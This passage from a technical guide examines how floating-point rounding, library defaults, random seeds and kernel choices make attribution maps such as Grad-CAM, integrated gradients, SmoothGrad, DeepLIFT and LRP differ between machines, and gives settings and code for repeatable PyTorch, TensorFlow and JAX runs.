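Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late layer, so it would have avoided most of the problems Lee found in the lower layers of Gemma-4. It also averages the gradient over 14 × 14 positions, which shrinks independent errors by a factor of 14.

Some networks leave almost no gradient error to average. In a ResNet, the last convolutional block feeds an average over all positions and then one linear layer. The derivative of the logit for class $c$ with respect to any position in feature map $k$ is therefore

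$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_{ck}}{Z}$$

where $w_{ck}$ is a fixed weight of the linear layer and $Z$ the number of positions. It doesn't depend on the activations at all, so forward errors can't disturb it. They still affect the feature maps $A^k$ that Grad-CAM adds up. This argument holds for the logit but not for the probability. VGG networks have ReLU layers after the last convolution, so switches there can still change the weights.

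Grad-CAM's final ReLU cannot enlarge a difference between two maps, but rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 can. If nearly all the weighted sums are negative, the largest value left after the ReLU may be tiny, and dividing by it magnifies any error it contains.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Two related methods replace some derivatives with ratios. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed, runs both the input and a baseline through the network. For an activation function $\varphi$ with input $z$, and $z'$ for the baseline, its Rescale rule uses the slope

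$$\frac{\varphi(z) - \varphi(z')}{z - z'}$$

For ReLU, the DeepLIFT slope can be more tolerant of rounding than the derivative. In the one-unit example above, rounding gave $z = -0.001$ on one machine and $0.003$ on the other, and the derivative jumped from 0 to 1. If the baseline gives $z' = 1$, the DeepLIFT slopes are 0.999 and 1. If it gives $z' = -1$, they are 0 and 0.003. The slope changes by a large amount only when $z'$ is also close to zero.

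Smooth functions are more sensitive to rounding when $z$ and $z'$ are nearly equal. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ has slope 0.25 at zero. In FP32, with $z' = 0$, the computed ratio is 0 for $z = 10^{-7}$ and about 0.40 for $z = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, because FP32 numbers near 0.5 are too widely spaced to represent such small differences accurately. A program can avoid this by using the ordinary derivative when $z$ and $z'$ are very close.

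*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the score and distributes it backwards as "relevance". A unit $j$ with input $z_j = \sum_i a_iw_{ij}$ passes its relevance $R_j$ on in proportion to each contribution, and a small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Suppose one input contributes 1.00 to $z_j$, but the other contributions nearly cancel it, so that $z_j$ is 0.003 on one machine and 0.004 on another. With $R_j = 0.01$ and no $\varepsilon$, that input receives 3.33 on the first machine and 2.50 on the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it receives 0.0971 and 0.0962. These agree to within 1%, but the inputs together receive only about 3% to 4% of $R_j$, and $\varepsilon$ absorbs the rest.

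This danger is smaller in an ordinary ReLU network. Sarpong and Commey note that LRP with the $\varepsilon$ rule reduces to gradient times input when such a network has no bias terms. A unit with a small $z_j$ then also has a proportionally small $R_j$, so the small factor cancels when $R_j$ is divided by $z_j$. The danger is greater when relevance is not proportional to the activation, which can happen when the program applies different LRP rules in different layers.

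### How Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path

Ordinary integrated gradients fixes all its points in advance, so an error at one point cannot move the next. Kapishnikov and colleagues designed Guided Integrated Gradients to avoid regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, and for that the path has to depend on the model. It works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the derivative for every pixel.
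2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their value in the image, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only these pixels towards their final values, and add the derivative times the distance moved to each one's score.
4. Compute the derivatives again at the new point, and repeat until every pixel matches the image.

The second step contains a threshold. Rounding can reverse the order of two pixels with almost the same derivative, so that one machine moves a pixel that the other does not. From then on, the machines evaluate different images, which differ by far more than the rounding error that caused the divergence.

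A function with two inputs shows how far this can go. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and move one input at a time. The derivatives are $x_2$ for the first input and $x_1$ for the second, so both start at zero. In exact arithmetic the tie means that both inputs move together, and each scores 0.5. Suppose rounding makes the first derivative look slightly smaller. The program moves $x_1$, which raises the derivative for $x_2$, so $x_1$ remains the preferred choice until it reaches 1. Only then does $x_2$ move:

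| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rounding favours $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounding favours $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A rounding error of any size can reverse the explanation. The completeness check still passes, because the scores along any path add up to the same total.

Near-ties are common in a trained network, though exact ties are rare. If the derivatives for a 224 × 224 colour image followed a standard normal distribution and differed between machines by about $10^{-6}$, the first selections would differ by about one swap every 17 steps. Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps, so a run would probably include at least one swap even in FP32. With differences of $10^{-2}$, which are plausible for BF16, there would be about 600 swaps in the first step. How much one swap alters the finished map depends on the network,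 and nobody seems to have measured it.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also describe *anchors*, points on the straight line from baseline to input that the guided path must pass through. They introduced anchors to keep the path short, but these should also limit the effect of rounding, because both machines return to the same image at each one. In the two-input example, 20 anchors narrow the worst-case scores from 0 and 1 to 0.476 and 0.524. Some difference remains because the scores collected before an anchor still differ.

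*Self-guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) describes SIGMA, a newer method that needs no baseline and also uses the model to construct its path. Rounding could affect this path too, but how strongly would depend on whether SIGMA makes similar all-or-nothing selections.

### Guided maps on a CPU and a GPU

This way of choosing the path could explain the stark difference between GPU and CPU maps that Singhi and Kumari noticed in *Strengthening Interpretability*. This is an inference, and the paper gives no numbers for the comparison. Different settings or a programming error could have the same effect. TF32 is an unlikely cause if they used the Nvidia V100 from their main experiments, because that GPU has no TF32 mode.

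An experiment could test the path explanation. One machine saves every image along its guided path, and the other computes gradients at exactly those images. If the maps then agree, the selection of pixels caused the difference. Running ordinary integrated gradients on both machines would be a useful control.

In their follow-up test, Singhi and Kumari computed maps of original images and of copies compressed as JPEGs at a 75% setting, using the InceptionV3 classifier, and reported the negative logarithm of the mean squared difference. Higher numbers mean more similar maps. *Blur integrated gradients* uses a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, and IDGI is a modification that one can apply to all three methods:

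| Method | Alone | With IDGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 2.619 | 8.949 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.845 | 8.029 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 3.466 | 8.778 |

Singhi and Kumari conclude that the guided method is the least stable and that IDGI makes all three more stable. But compression changes the input, and any pixel that changes in an 8-bit image changes by at least 1/255 of the full range, more than 60,000 times the unit roundoff of FP32. The test therefore measures sensitivity to visible or nearly visible changes in the image, which may or may not correlate with sensitivity to rounding.

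The ranking is doubtful even as a test of compression. The mean squared difference depends on the size of the scores, and Singhi and Kumari do not state whether they normalised the maps or which logarithm they used. Multiplying all scores by 10 makes the squared difference 100 times as large without making the method any less stable. Guided scores 7.7 times as large as those of ordinary integrated gradients would explain the entire gap between 2.619 and 0.845 if the logarithms are base 10, and scores 2.4 times as large would explain it if they are natural.

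Scale could matter even more for IDGI. At each step, it divides the change in the output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients, so the pixels' scores all have the same sign and add up to that change. Ordinary integrated gradients can reach the same total with much larger positive and negative scores that cancel. Unnormalised IDGI maps would therefore tend to contain smaller numbers and have smaller squared differences. The test needs repeating on normalised maps before anyone relies on the ranking.

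### Masks instead of gradients

Methods that hide parts of an image and measure how the prediction changes are affected only by errors in the output, which are often much smaller than errors in the gradient. In the FP16 comparison mentioned earlier, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) averaged 3,000 random masks per image, weighting each mask by the class probability the network gave to the masked image, and repeated the procedure five times.

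Using FP16 for the forward passes changed the average quality score by −0.004%, and storing the maps in FP16 as well changed it by 0.011%. Individual scores changed more, but gains and losses cancel in the average. With FP16 forward passes alone, 98% of the scores stayed within about 2.5% of their FP32 values, and within 5% with any combination of FP16 settings. With the maps stored in FP32, 86.9% of them correctly pointed to the object, whether the forward passes used FP16 or FP32.

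The random masks mattered more than the format. Across the five repetitions, the quality score had an average standard deviation of 0.0272 in both FP16 and FP32. The first requirement for reproducing such a map is therefore to use the same masks. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 3,000 masks require 3,000 forward passes, while plain saliency needs one forward and one backward pass.

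### What a more tolerant method costs

Tolerance to rounding is only worth having if the map still answers the question. Grad-CAM, for example, gives up detail, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes its late-layer feature maps as usually more informative about the class than pixel gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well several methods separated the relevant parts of an image from the background, as marked by people. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

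| Method | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradients | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

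The ImageNet figures are for an Inception network, and each dataset had its own model. Agreement with human markings doesn't prove that a map describes the model correctly, but the table shows that no method is best on every dataset. SmoothGrad improved scores on photographs but lowered them on retina scans, where the relevant spots can be small. Grad-CAM scored well on ImageNet but below chance on Open Images. The edge detector doesn't use the model, so changing the network's precision wouldn't change its map, yet it still beat plain gradients on Open Images.

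For the guided method, using 20 anchors did little harm on photographs and helped greatly on retina scans, so there is little reason to leave them out when someone else has to reproduce the map. Saving the path with the map would also let that person repeat the calculation at the same points. When fine detail matters and nothing requires a guided path, ordinary integrated gradients or signed SmoothGrad is safer, with both passes and the running total in FP32. When only the rough location of the evidence matters, Grad-CAM on the logit is usually the gradient-based method least sensitive to rounding.

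## Separating rounding from differences between explanation libraries

Two explanation libraries can compute different quantities under the same method name. Their explanation maps then differ even in exact arithmetic, and the difference can be thousands of times larger than rounding error.

Running both programs in FP64 with the same weights and input helps tell the two causes apart. The unit roundoff of FP64 is about 500 million times smaller than that of FP32, so a gap caused by rounding should almost vanish. If the gap stays about the same size, it comes from the settings or the formulas.

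*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) directly compares attribution maps from innsight, an R package, and five Python libraries, using 1,600 small untrained networks run only on CPUs. Plain gradients and gradient times input mostly agreed to within 10⁻⁶, which the study treats as normal for FP32. Larger gaps appeared in methods that leave more choices to the implementer. Agreement may be weaker for large trained networks, but the result suggests comparing plain gradients early when two programs give different explanations. If the gradients match, the programs almost certainly use the same input, model and target, and the difference arises in a later step.

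### An order of checks

1. Compare the input arrays after image decoding, resizing and scaling.
2. Compare the weights and layer constants, then the outputs for one saved input.
3. Check that both programs explain the same number, for example the logit of the same class, and compare plain gradients.
4. Compare the baselines as the arrays that enter the model.
5. Compare the integration rule and the number of steps.
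6. Use the same random draws.
7. For DeepLIFT and LRP, compare the propagation rules and stabilising constants.
8. For the same methods, check how each program treats batch normalisation.
9. Compare maps before upsampling.
10. Compare signed scores before any normalisation for display.

### Inputs and converted models

Two JPEG decoders can return slightly different pixel values for the same image, and two resizing methods can differ much more. Shrinking the four pixels 0, 255, 255, 0 to a single pixel gives 255 if the program interpolates between the middle two and 127.5 if it averages all four. Saving the preprocessed input array and loading it in both programs removes these differences.

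Converting a model from one framework to another can change its constants even if every weight is correct. Batch normalisation, for instance, rescales an activation $z$ with a stored mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

The default $\varepsilon$ is 10⁻⁵ in PyTorch and 10⁻³ in Keras, a common interface to TensorFlow. Converting a model from PyTorch to Keras and leaving $\varepsilon$ at the Keras default shrinks the layer's derivative by 0.05% where the variance is 1 and by 4.6% where it is 0.01. Even the smaller change is over 8,000 times the unit roundoff of FP32.

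Padding can also change between frameworks. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time over an image of even width, TensorFlow's "same" padding adds zeros only at the right and bottom edges. A PyTorch convolution with a padding of 1 adds zeros on all sides, so the filter reads windows shifted by one pixel. The predicted class may stay the same despite this shift, so the check should compare all the logits.

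Both models also need to be in evaluation mode, because in training mode batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch. For integrated gradients, that batch may consist of points along the path, so the map would depend on the batch size.

### What the defaults compute

Captum and Zennit are libraries for PyTorch, and Xplique works with Keras models. The table draws on the *Integrated Gradients* and SmoothGrad pages of Captum and Xplique, and on the Zennit documentation. It takes Zennit's integration rule from the innsight study, which took the rule from the code of version 0.5.1.

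| Default | Captum | Zennit | Xplique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output explained | The class the user names | All outputs, weighted by their values | The class the user names |
| Integration rule | Gauss–Legendre | Right endpoints | Trapezoidal |
| Integration steps | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad samples | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad noise $\sigma$ | 1.0 | 0.1 × the input's range | 0.2 |

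If the user names no output, Zennit's plain gradient is

$$\sum_c S_c(x)\,\nabla S_c(x)$$

which mixes the explanations of all classes. Passing a list with a 1 for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere gives the ordinary gradient. Xplique explains the model's last layer by default, so it explains a probability if the model ends in softmax, although its documentation recommends the layer before. innsight explains the logits of a classifier by default.

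All three libraries in the table use a baseline of 0, but the colour this represents depends on how the program scales images. For pixels between 0 and 1, zero is black. After the usual normalisation for ImageNet models, zero is the average colour of the training photographs and black is about −2. A black pixel always scores zero with a black baseline, because it doesn't change along the path, but it can have a large score when the baseline is the average colour. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from differences in baseline, because changing the baseline changes what a method measures.

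The noise level has the same problem. Captum's $\sigma$ of 1.0 is about 21% of the range of a normalised ImageNet photograph, close to what Smilkov and colleagues recommend. For pixels scaled between 0 and 1, the same $\sigma$ equals the whole range.

Published methods sections often don't state these choices explicitly. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of what drives explanations of image classifiers, reports using Captum 0.7.0 for several methods "with their default values" and Zennit for one version of LRP. A reader can reconstruct the settings only because the study gives the Captum version and the LRP constants.

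### Integration error

The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows how much the integration rule can matter. With baseline 0 and input 1, the exact integrated gradient is $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. The derivative is $2x$, so fifty steps give

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=0}^{49}\frac{2k}{50} = 0.98 \quad\text{(left endpoints)},\qquad \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\frac{2k}{50} = 1.02 \quad\text{(right endpoints)}$$

Each sum is off by 0.02, which is more than 300,000 times the unit roundoff of FP32. FP64 would give the same two values. With 20 steps, Zennit's default, the right-endpoint sum is 1.05. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the left and right sums, gives exactly 1. So does Gauss–Legendre, which uses unevenly spaced points with different weights.

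The trapezoidal and midpoint rules are exact here because the derivative is a straight line. In a ReLU network the derivative jumps, so both rules can be inexact. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.305)$, the exact answer is 0.695, but with fifty steps the trapezoidal rule gives 0.69 and the midpoint rule gives 0.70.

Increasing the number of steps in both programs shows whether integration error is the cause. In the $x^2$ example, doubling the steps to 100 halves the error of the right-endpoint sum to 0.01. Rounding error does not fall in this way. With ReLU networks, integration error falls less regularly, but the two maps should still approach each other. Captum can also return the *convergence delta*, the difference between the sum of the scores and the total that completeness requires.

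Two libraries can use the same integration rule and number of steps and still round differently. Alibi Explain, a library from Seldon, has the same integration rule, step count and baseline as Captum, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*. But it processes at most 100 points at a time, while Captum processes all of them together unless the user sets a limit. For ten images with 50 steps each, Captum sends 500 points through the network in one batch and Alibi Explain sends five batches of 100.

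### Why one seed gives different noise

SmoothGrad needs random noise, and a *seed* is meant to make it repeatable. In the PyTorch forum thread *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated*, seed 10 gives −0.6014, −1.0122 and −0.3023 on a CPU, but −0.1029, 1.6810 and −0.2708 on a GPU. Each device repeats its own numbers on every run.

A seed only sets the starting point of a random number generator, and the CPU and GPU use different generators. They may also convert the generator's output into Gaussian numbers differently. According to MathWorks' *Control Random Number Generation Across GPU and CPU*, MATLAB's main CPU session uses the Mersenne Twister generator with the Ziggurat method, while the GPU uses Threefry with the Box–Muller method.

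Two GPUs can generate different random numbers from the same seed when the array is long. In *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, a respondent states that the same seed and software versions should give the same numbers on different GPUs, but the example draws only one number. In *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, a user drew a million uniform numbers with one seed on three GPUs. The RTX 3090's numbers matched those from the A100 and H100 only up to position 125,952, and the A100's and H100's numbers diverged from each other at position 221,184.

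Those positions equal the number of threads that the RTX 3090 and the A100, respectively, can hold at once, so PyTorch probably divides the random stream among threads. If Gaussian draws split at the same place, a single noisy copy of a 224 × 224 colour image would differ between the two GPUs in 24,576 of its 150,528 values. The split may come earlier, since another user found in *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed* that Gaussian numbers from a laptop and from Google's Colab service diverged after the first 10,240.

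Captum draws SmoothGrad noise on the device that holds the input, so moving the input from CPU to GPU changes the noise. The effect is far larger than rounding. If single gradients vary by a typical amount $s$ from one noisy copy to another, two averages of $n$ gradients with independent noise typically differ by

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This is 63% of $s$ for Captum's default of five samples and 20% for fifty.

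Saving the noise removes this difference. One machine draws the noise arrays, and both machines load them, add them to the input and average the resulting gradients. Fifty FP32 arrays for a 224 × 224 colour image take about 30 MB. Captum's SmoothGrad function draws its own noise, so using saved noise requires a short loop around the plain gradient function.

### Propagation rules and batch normalisation

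DeepLIFT and LRP have no single formula for every layer, so libraries make their own choices. The innsight study compared implementations of DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. The shap library's results differed from innsight's mainly because the two handle max-pooling differently. For the LRP rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately, iNNvestigate's results differed clearly from innsight's, but only in networks with biases, because the two libraries split the bias into positive and negative parts in different ways.

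Stabilising constants matter when a denominator is small. In the earlier LRP example, a unit with $z_j = 0.003$ passed a score of 3.33 to one input when $\varepsilon$ was 0. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 lowers that score to 2.50, the same change that rounding caused there.

Rounding probably caused some of the differences between libraries in the innsight study. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule produced differences of up to 10⁻³, and every difference above 10⁻⁶ came from networks with tanh activation. The study attributes these to the flat ends of tanh, where nearly equal values make the rule's ratio inaccurate. Repeating those cases in FP64 would test this explanation.

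Batch normalisation causes another ambiguity in LRP, because two programs can explain the same function but assign different relevance to its inputs. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, and batch normalisation then subtracts 2, so that the output and its relevance are both 2. A program that passes the relevance through batch normalisation unchanged assigns 1.5 and 0.5 to the inputs. A program that merges the two layers treats −2 as a bias, and assigns 3 and 1 to the inputs and −2 to the bias.

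Zennit can do this merging automatically, as part of its *canonization*. It was the only library with such a feature in the comparison in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021). Merging leaves plain gradients and integrated gradients unchanged apart from rounding.

### From scores to a finished image

Programs can enlarge Grad-CAM maps to the size of the input in several ways. Stretching a row of two cells, [0, 1], to four pixels can give [0, 0, 1, 1] if the program copies the nearest cell. Linear interpolation gives [0, 0.25, 0.75, 1], or [0, 0.33, 0.67, 1] if the program places the outer cells exactly on the outer pixels. Comparing the maps before they are enlarged avoids these differences.

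Programs also combine the colour channels differently. According to a copy of the Xplique changelog from Safety CLI, Xplique takes the maximum for plain saliency and the mean for most other gradient methods. If a pixel's three derivatives are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, the maximum is 0.3 and the mean is 0. Programs that explain text likewise differ in how they combine the derivatives for a token's coordinates. Interpreto, a library for language models, can take the norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For the same three values, the norm is about 0.42 and the sum is 0.

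### Equal functions and nearly equal functions

Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires that networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal attributions. Integrated gradients satisfy this axiom in exact arithmetic. DeepLIFT and LRP don't, because their results also depend on how the network divides the function into layers.

Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

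$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The only difference is whether the program subtracts 1 before or after the inner ReLU. If $x_1$ is below 1, both outputs are 0, and otherwise the two formulas are the same. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the scores are:

| Method and network | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
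| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, $f$ or $g$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), $f$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), $g$ | 2 | −1 |

For DeepLIFT and LRP, checking that a converted model has the same outputs is therefore not enough. The layers have to match too.

Rounding usually makes the outputs of two implementations differ in the last digits, so the axiom makes no claim about their maps. Even for integrated gradients, nearly equal outputs don't guarantee nearly equal attributions. Suppose two functions differ by

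$$10^{-6}\sin\big(10^6\,(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

The outputs of the two functions never differ by more than a millionth. But on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the derivative of this difference is 1 for one input and −1 for the other. The integrated gradients scores therefore differ by the same amounts. These differences cancel in the total, so a completeness check would not reveal them.

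Rounding is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. A weaker form of the axiom remains useful. If two programs compute integrated gradients for the same network with the same settings, their maps should converge as precision increases, unless a point on the path lies exactly where a ReLU switches or pooling inputs tie. With DeepLIFT or LRP, a gap can persist in FP64 just because the two programs divide the same function into different layers.

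## Setting up a repeatable computation

When two programs compute the same quantity, any remaining differences between their results come from the arithmetic. Settings in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX can remove these differences between runs on one machine, so that an attribution map has the same bits every time. Getting the same bits on a different kind of machine requires special kernels, which are slower and have been tested mainly on language models. The evidence for this comes from documentation and from timings of training and inference, and nobody seems to have measured how much repeatability slows the computation of attribution maps.

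### Weights, inputs and random draws

The first step is to save the weights and the preprocessed input and record a checksum of each, such as SHA-256. Matching checksums show that two machines start from the same numbers. It is best to compute the checksums from the arrays, including their numeric format and shape, because two files can store the same weights differently.

Hashing a model's weights takes little time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the FP32 weights and optimizer state of a language model on an Apple M3 computer took about 2.5 seconds for one billion parameters and about 15 seconds for eight billion. Two thirds of that data was optimizer state, which isn't needed to compute an explanation.

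A checksum of the values can miss a difference in memory layout. A program can store the same matrix by rows or by columns, and Arun and colleagues note that the choice can change the order of additions. Calling `.contiguous()` in PyTorch puts an array into the standard layout, copying it if it was in another one.

The next step is to put the model in evaluation mode with `model.eval()`, which turns off dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training. Switching off gradients for the weights saves time and memory and removes some order-dependent operations that the explanation map doesn't need.

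For SmoothGrad and other methods that draw random numbers, a fixed seed reproduces the draws in repeated runs on one machine, and loading the saved noise reproduces them on any other. With a *counter-based* generator, the noise doesn't need to be saved, because the generator computes the random number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, however many threads share the work. Donaghy and colleagues use one to draw the same numbers on CPUs and on Nvidia and Apple GPUs.

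### Framework settings

| Purpose | PyTorch | TensorFlow | JAX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic operations | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | `tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism()` | `--xla_gpu_deterministic_ops=true` |
| No kernel selection by timing | `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | Covered by the call above | `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0` |
| Full FP32 matrix products | `NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE=0` | `tf.config.experimental.enable_tensor_float_32_execution(False)` | `jax_default_matmul_precision` set to `highest` |

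The names in the JAX column are from 2025 releases. The two that start with dashes go in the environment variable `XLA_FLAGS`, which configures JAX's compiler. These two names can change between releases, so they need checking against the installed version.

For a PyTorch model `model`, a saved input `x` and a class `c`, the whole set-up is short:

```python
import os
os.environ["CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG"] = ":4096:8"
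os.environ["NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE"] = "0"

import torch
from torch.nn.attention import sdpa_kernel, SDPBackend

torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False

model.eval().requires_grad_(False)
x.requires_grad_(True)

with sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH):
    score = model(x)[0, c]
    gradient, = torch.autograd.grad(score, x)
```

With deterministic algorithms on, PyTorch's order-dependent operations either switch to a repeatable version or stop with an error. The setting also covers convolutions, so `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic` isn't needed. According to PyTorch, it has also applied to compiled models since version 2.10. The setting reduces speed, but PyTorch gives no figures, so the only way to find out by how much is to time the model with and without it. Turning off cuDNN's selection of convolution algorithms by timing can also slow convolutions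 down.

TensorFlow offers a similar guarantee. According to the documentation for *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism*, turning on this setting makes an operation return exactly the same output whenever it runs with the same inputs on the same hardware, though the model may run slower.

`CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` fixes the scratch memory of cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. The default is about 8 MiB per allocation, and `:4096:8` raises it to 32 MiB. PyTorch also accepts `:16:8`, which takes only 128 KiB. The *Reproducibility* page doesn't mention this variable, but PyTorch warns in its description of the deterministic setting that some operations stop with an error if the variable isn't set. The scratch memory takes up so little space that there is no reason to leave the variable unset.

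According to PyTorch, the TF32 override applies to all kernels and takes priority over every other PyTorch setting. TensorFlow uses TF32 by default on GPUs that support it, according to *tf.config.experimental.enable_tensor_float_32_execution*. Matrix products and convolutions are much slower in full FP32 on those GPUs.

One way to check whether the precision setting worked is to multiply a 256 × 256 matrix that has $1 + 2^{-12}$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere by the identity matrix. The diagonal of the result is 1.000244 in FP32 but 1 in TF32 and BF16. Convolutions and custom kernels need separate tests because they may not use the same setting.

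### Batch size and attention

The batch size and the padded length of each text have to be the same in every run. A smaller last batch is easy to miss. Splitting fifty integration points into batches of 16 leaves a last batch of two, which may use a different kernel from the others, while batches of ten divide evenly. Two machines can only share a batch size that fits in the smaller one's memory, so the larger GPU may run below its full speed.

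For models with attention, the backward pass depends on which implementation PyTorch uses:

| Attention implementation | Deterministic setting on | Same setting with `warn_only=True` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary matrix products (`MATH`) | Repeatable | Repeatable |
| FlashAttention | Repeatable | Can vary |
| Memory-efficient | Repeatable | Can vary |
| cuDNN | Switched off | Can vary |

`MATH` is the simplest choice for short inputs, but it stores every attention weight. With 4,096 tokens and 32 attention heads, that takes 2.1 GB per layer in FP32, and the backward pass needs the weights from all layers. For longer inputs, the memory-efficient implementation is usually better in FP32, and FlashAttention is usually better in 16 bits. FlexAttention, which lets developers write their own attention patterns, also has a deterministic backward pass on Nvidia GPUs since PyTorch 2.13.

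Everyone who repeats the calculation has to use the same implementation. Implementations add terms in different orders, so each can produce the same result on every run but a different result from the others.

### Repeating the run

The last step is to compute the map again and compare the bits. A few repetitions can miss a rare difference. If the order of atomic additions changes the result in 10% of runs, ten repetitions will all agree 35% of the time, and thirty will all agree 4% of the time. Some of the repetitions should start in a fresh process, so that the program chooses its kernels again.

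Comparing checksums is stricter than testing whether the numbers are equal, because an equality test treats 0 and −0 as the same although their bits differ. An equality test also treats NaN as different from itself, even when the bits match. Repeating a map takes as much computation as producing it the first time, so the check has to be limited to a few inputs, including the longest one.

### Why the guarantee ends at one machine

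A deterministic mode controls thread timing, but different processors can still use different kernels and reduction orders. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee identical results across platforms, or even across its own releases.

Two machines can also disagree about a calculation that involves no reordering at all. Many processors can compute $a \times b + c$ in one *fused* instruction that rounds once, or as a multiplication and an addition that each round. To three significant digits, take

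$$1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$$

The exact product is 1.0201, so the fused instruction returns 0.0001. Separate instructions round the product to 1.02 and return 0. Donaghy and colleagues point out that compilers choose between the two differently depending on the hardware.

Very small numbers can also make results differ between devices. Apple GPUs replace FP32 numbers below the normal range with zero, while CPUs and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default. A derivative of 10⁻³⁹ therefore becomes zero on an Apple GPU.

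Averaging can give results that differ in the last bit between a CPU and an Nvidia GPU. A CPU divides an array by a whole number directly, but an Nvidia GPU multiplies it by the rounded reciprocal. The results can differ unless the divisor is a power of two. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both end with such a division, so 64 steps or samples are a better choice than 50 if the results have to match bit for bit.

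### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel produces bitwise-identical output for a given input at any batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for normalisation, matrix products and attention, the three operations in a language model that contain sums.

It uses a single kernel configuration for matrix products of all shapes and doesn't split the sums between cores. Attention over a long text would be too slow without splitting, so the attention kernel fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts. A sum over 1,000 positions always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many other positions the GPU is processing.

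The matrix products were about 20% slower than with cuBLAS. In a test of Qwen-3-8B on one GPU, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The kernels were not fully optimised, so these figures give little indication of the smallest possible slowdown.

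For integrated gradients, such kernels would let two people use different batch sizes and still get the same map, provided that the backward pass is also batch-invariant. Thinking Machines tested only the forward pass. The input gradient of a linear layer is a matrix product, so the replacement kernel could compute it, but the backward pass of attention needs separate work. Methods that only hide parts of the input can use the kernels as they are. The kernels do not ensure matching results across GPU models or software versions.

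### The same order on every device

RepOps is the Gensyn library that lets OPEN-1B produce the same bits on different hardware. *Verde* first described the library, along with a system for checking outsourced computations. In this system, a client gives the same job to several providers, and if their results differ, a referee finds out who made the error. This works only if honest providers always get the same bits.

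In a matrix product, every output number is a separate sum. RepOps computes many of these sums in parallel but adds the terms within each one in a fixed sequence. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, so that their results are repeatable too.

Arun and colleagues compared the speed of RepOps with PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs, using FP32 and a single GPU at a time. The table shows the extra time:

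| Model and GPU | Inference | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

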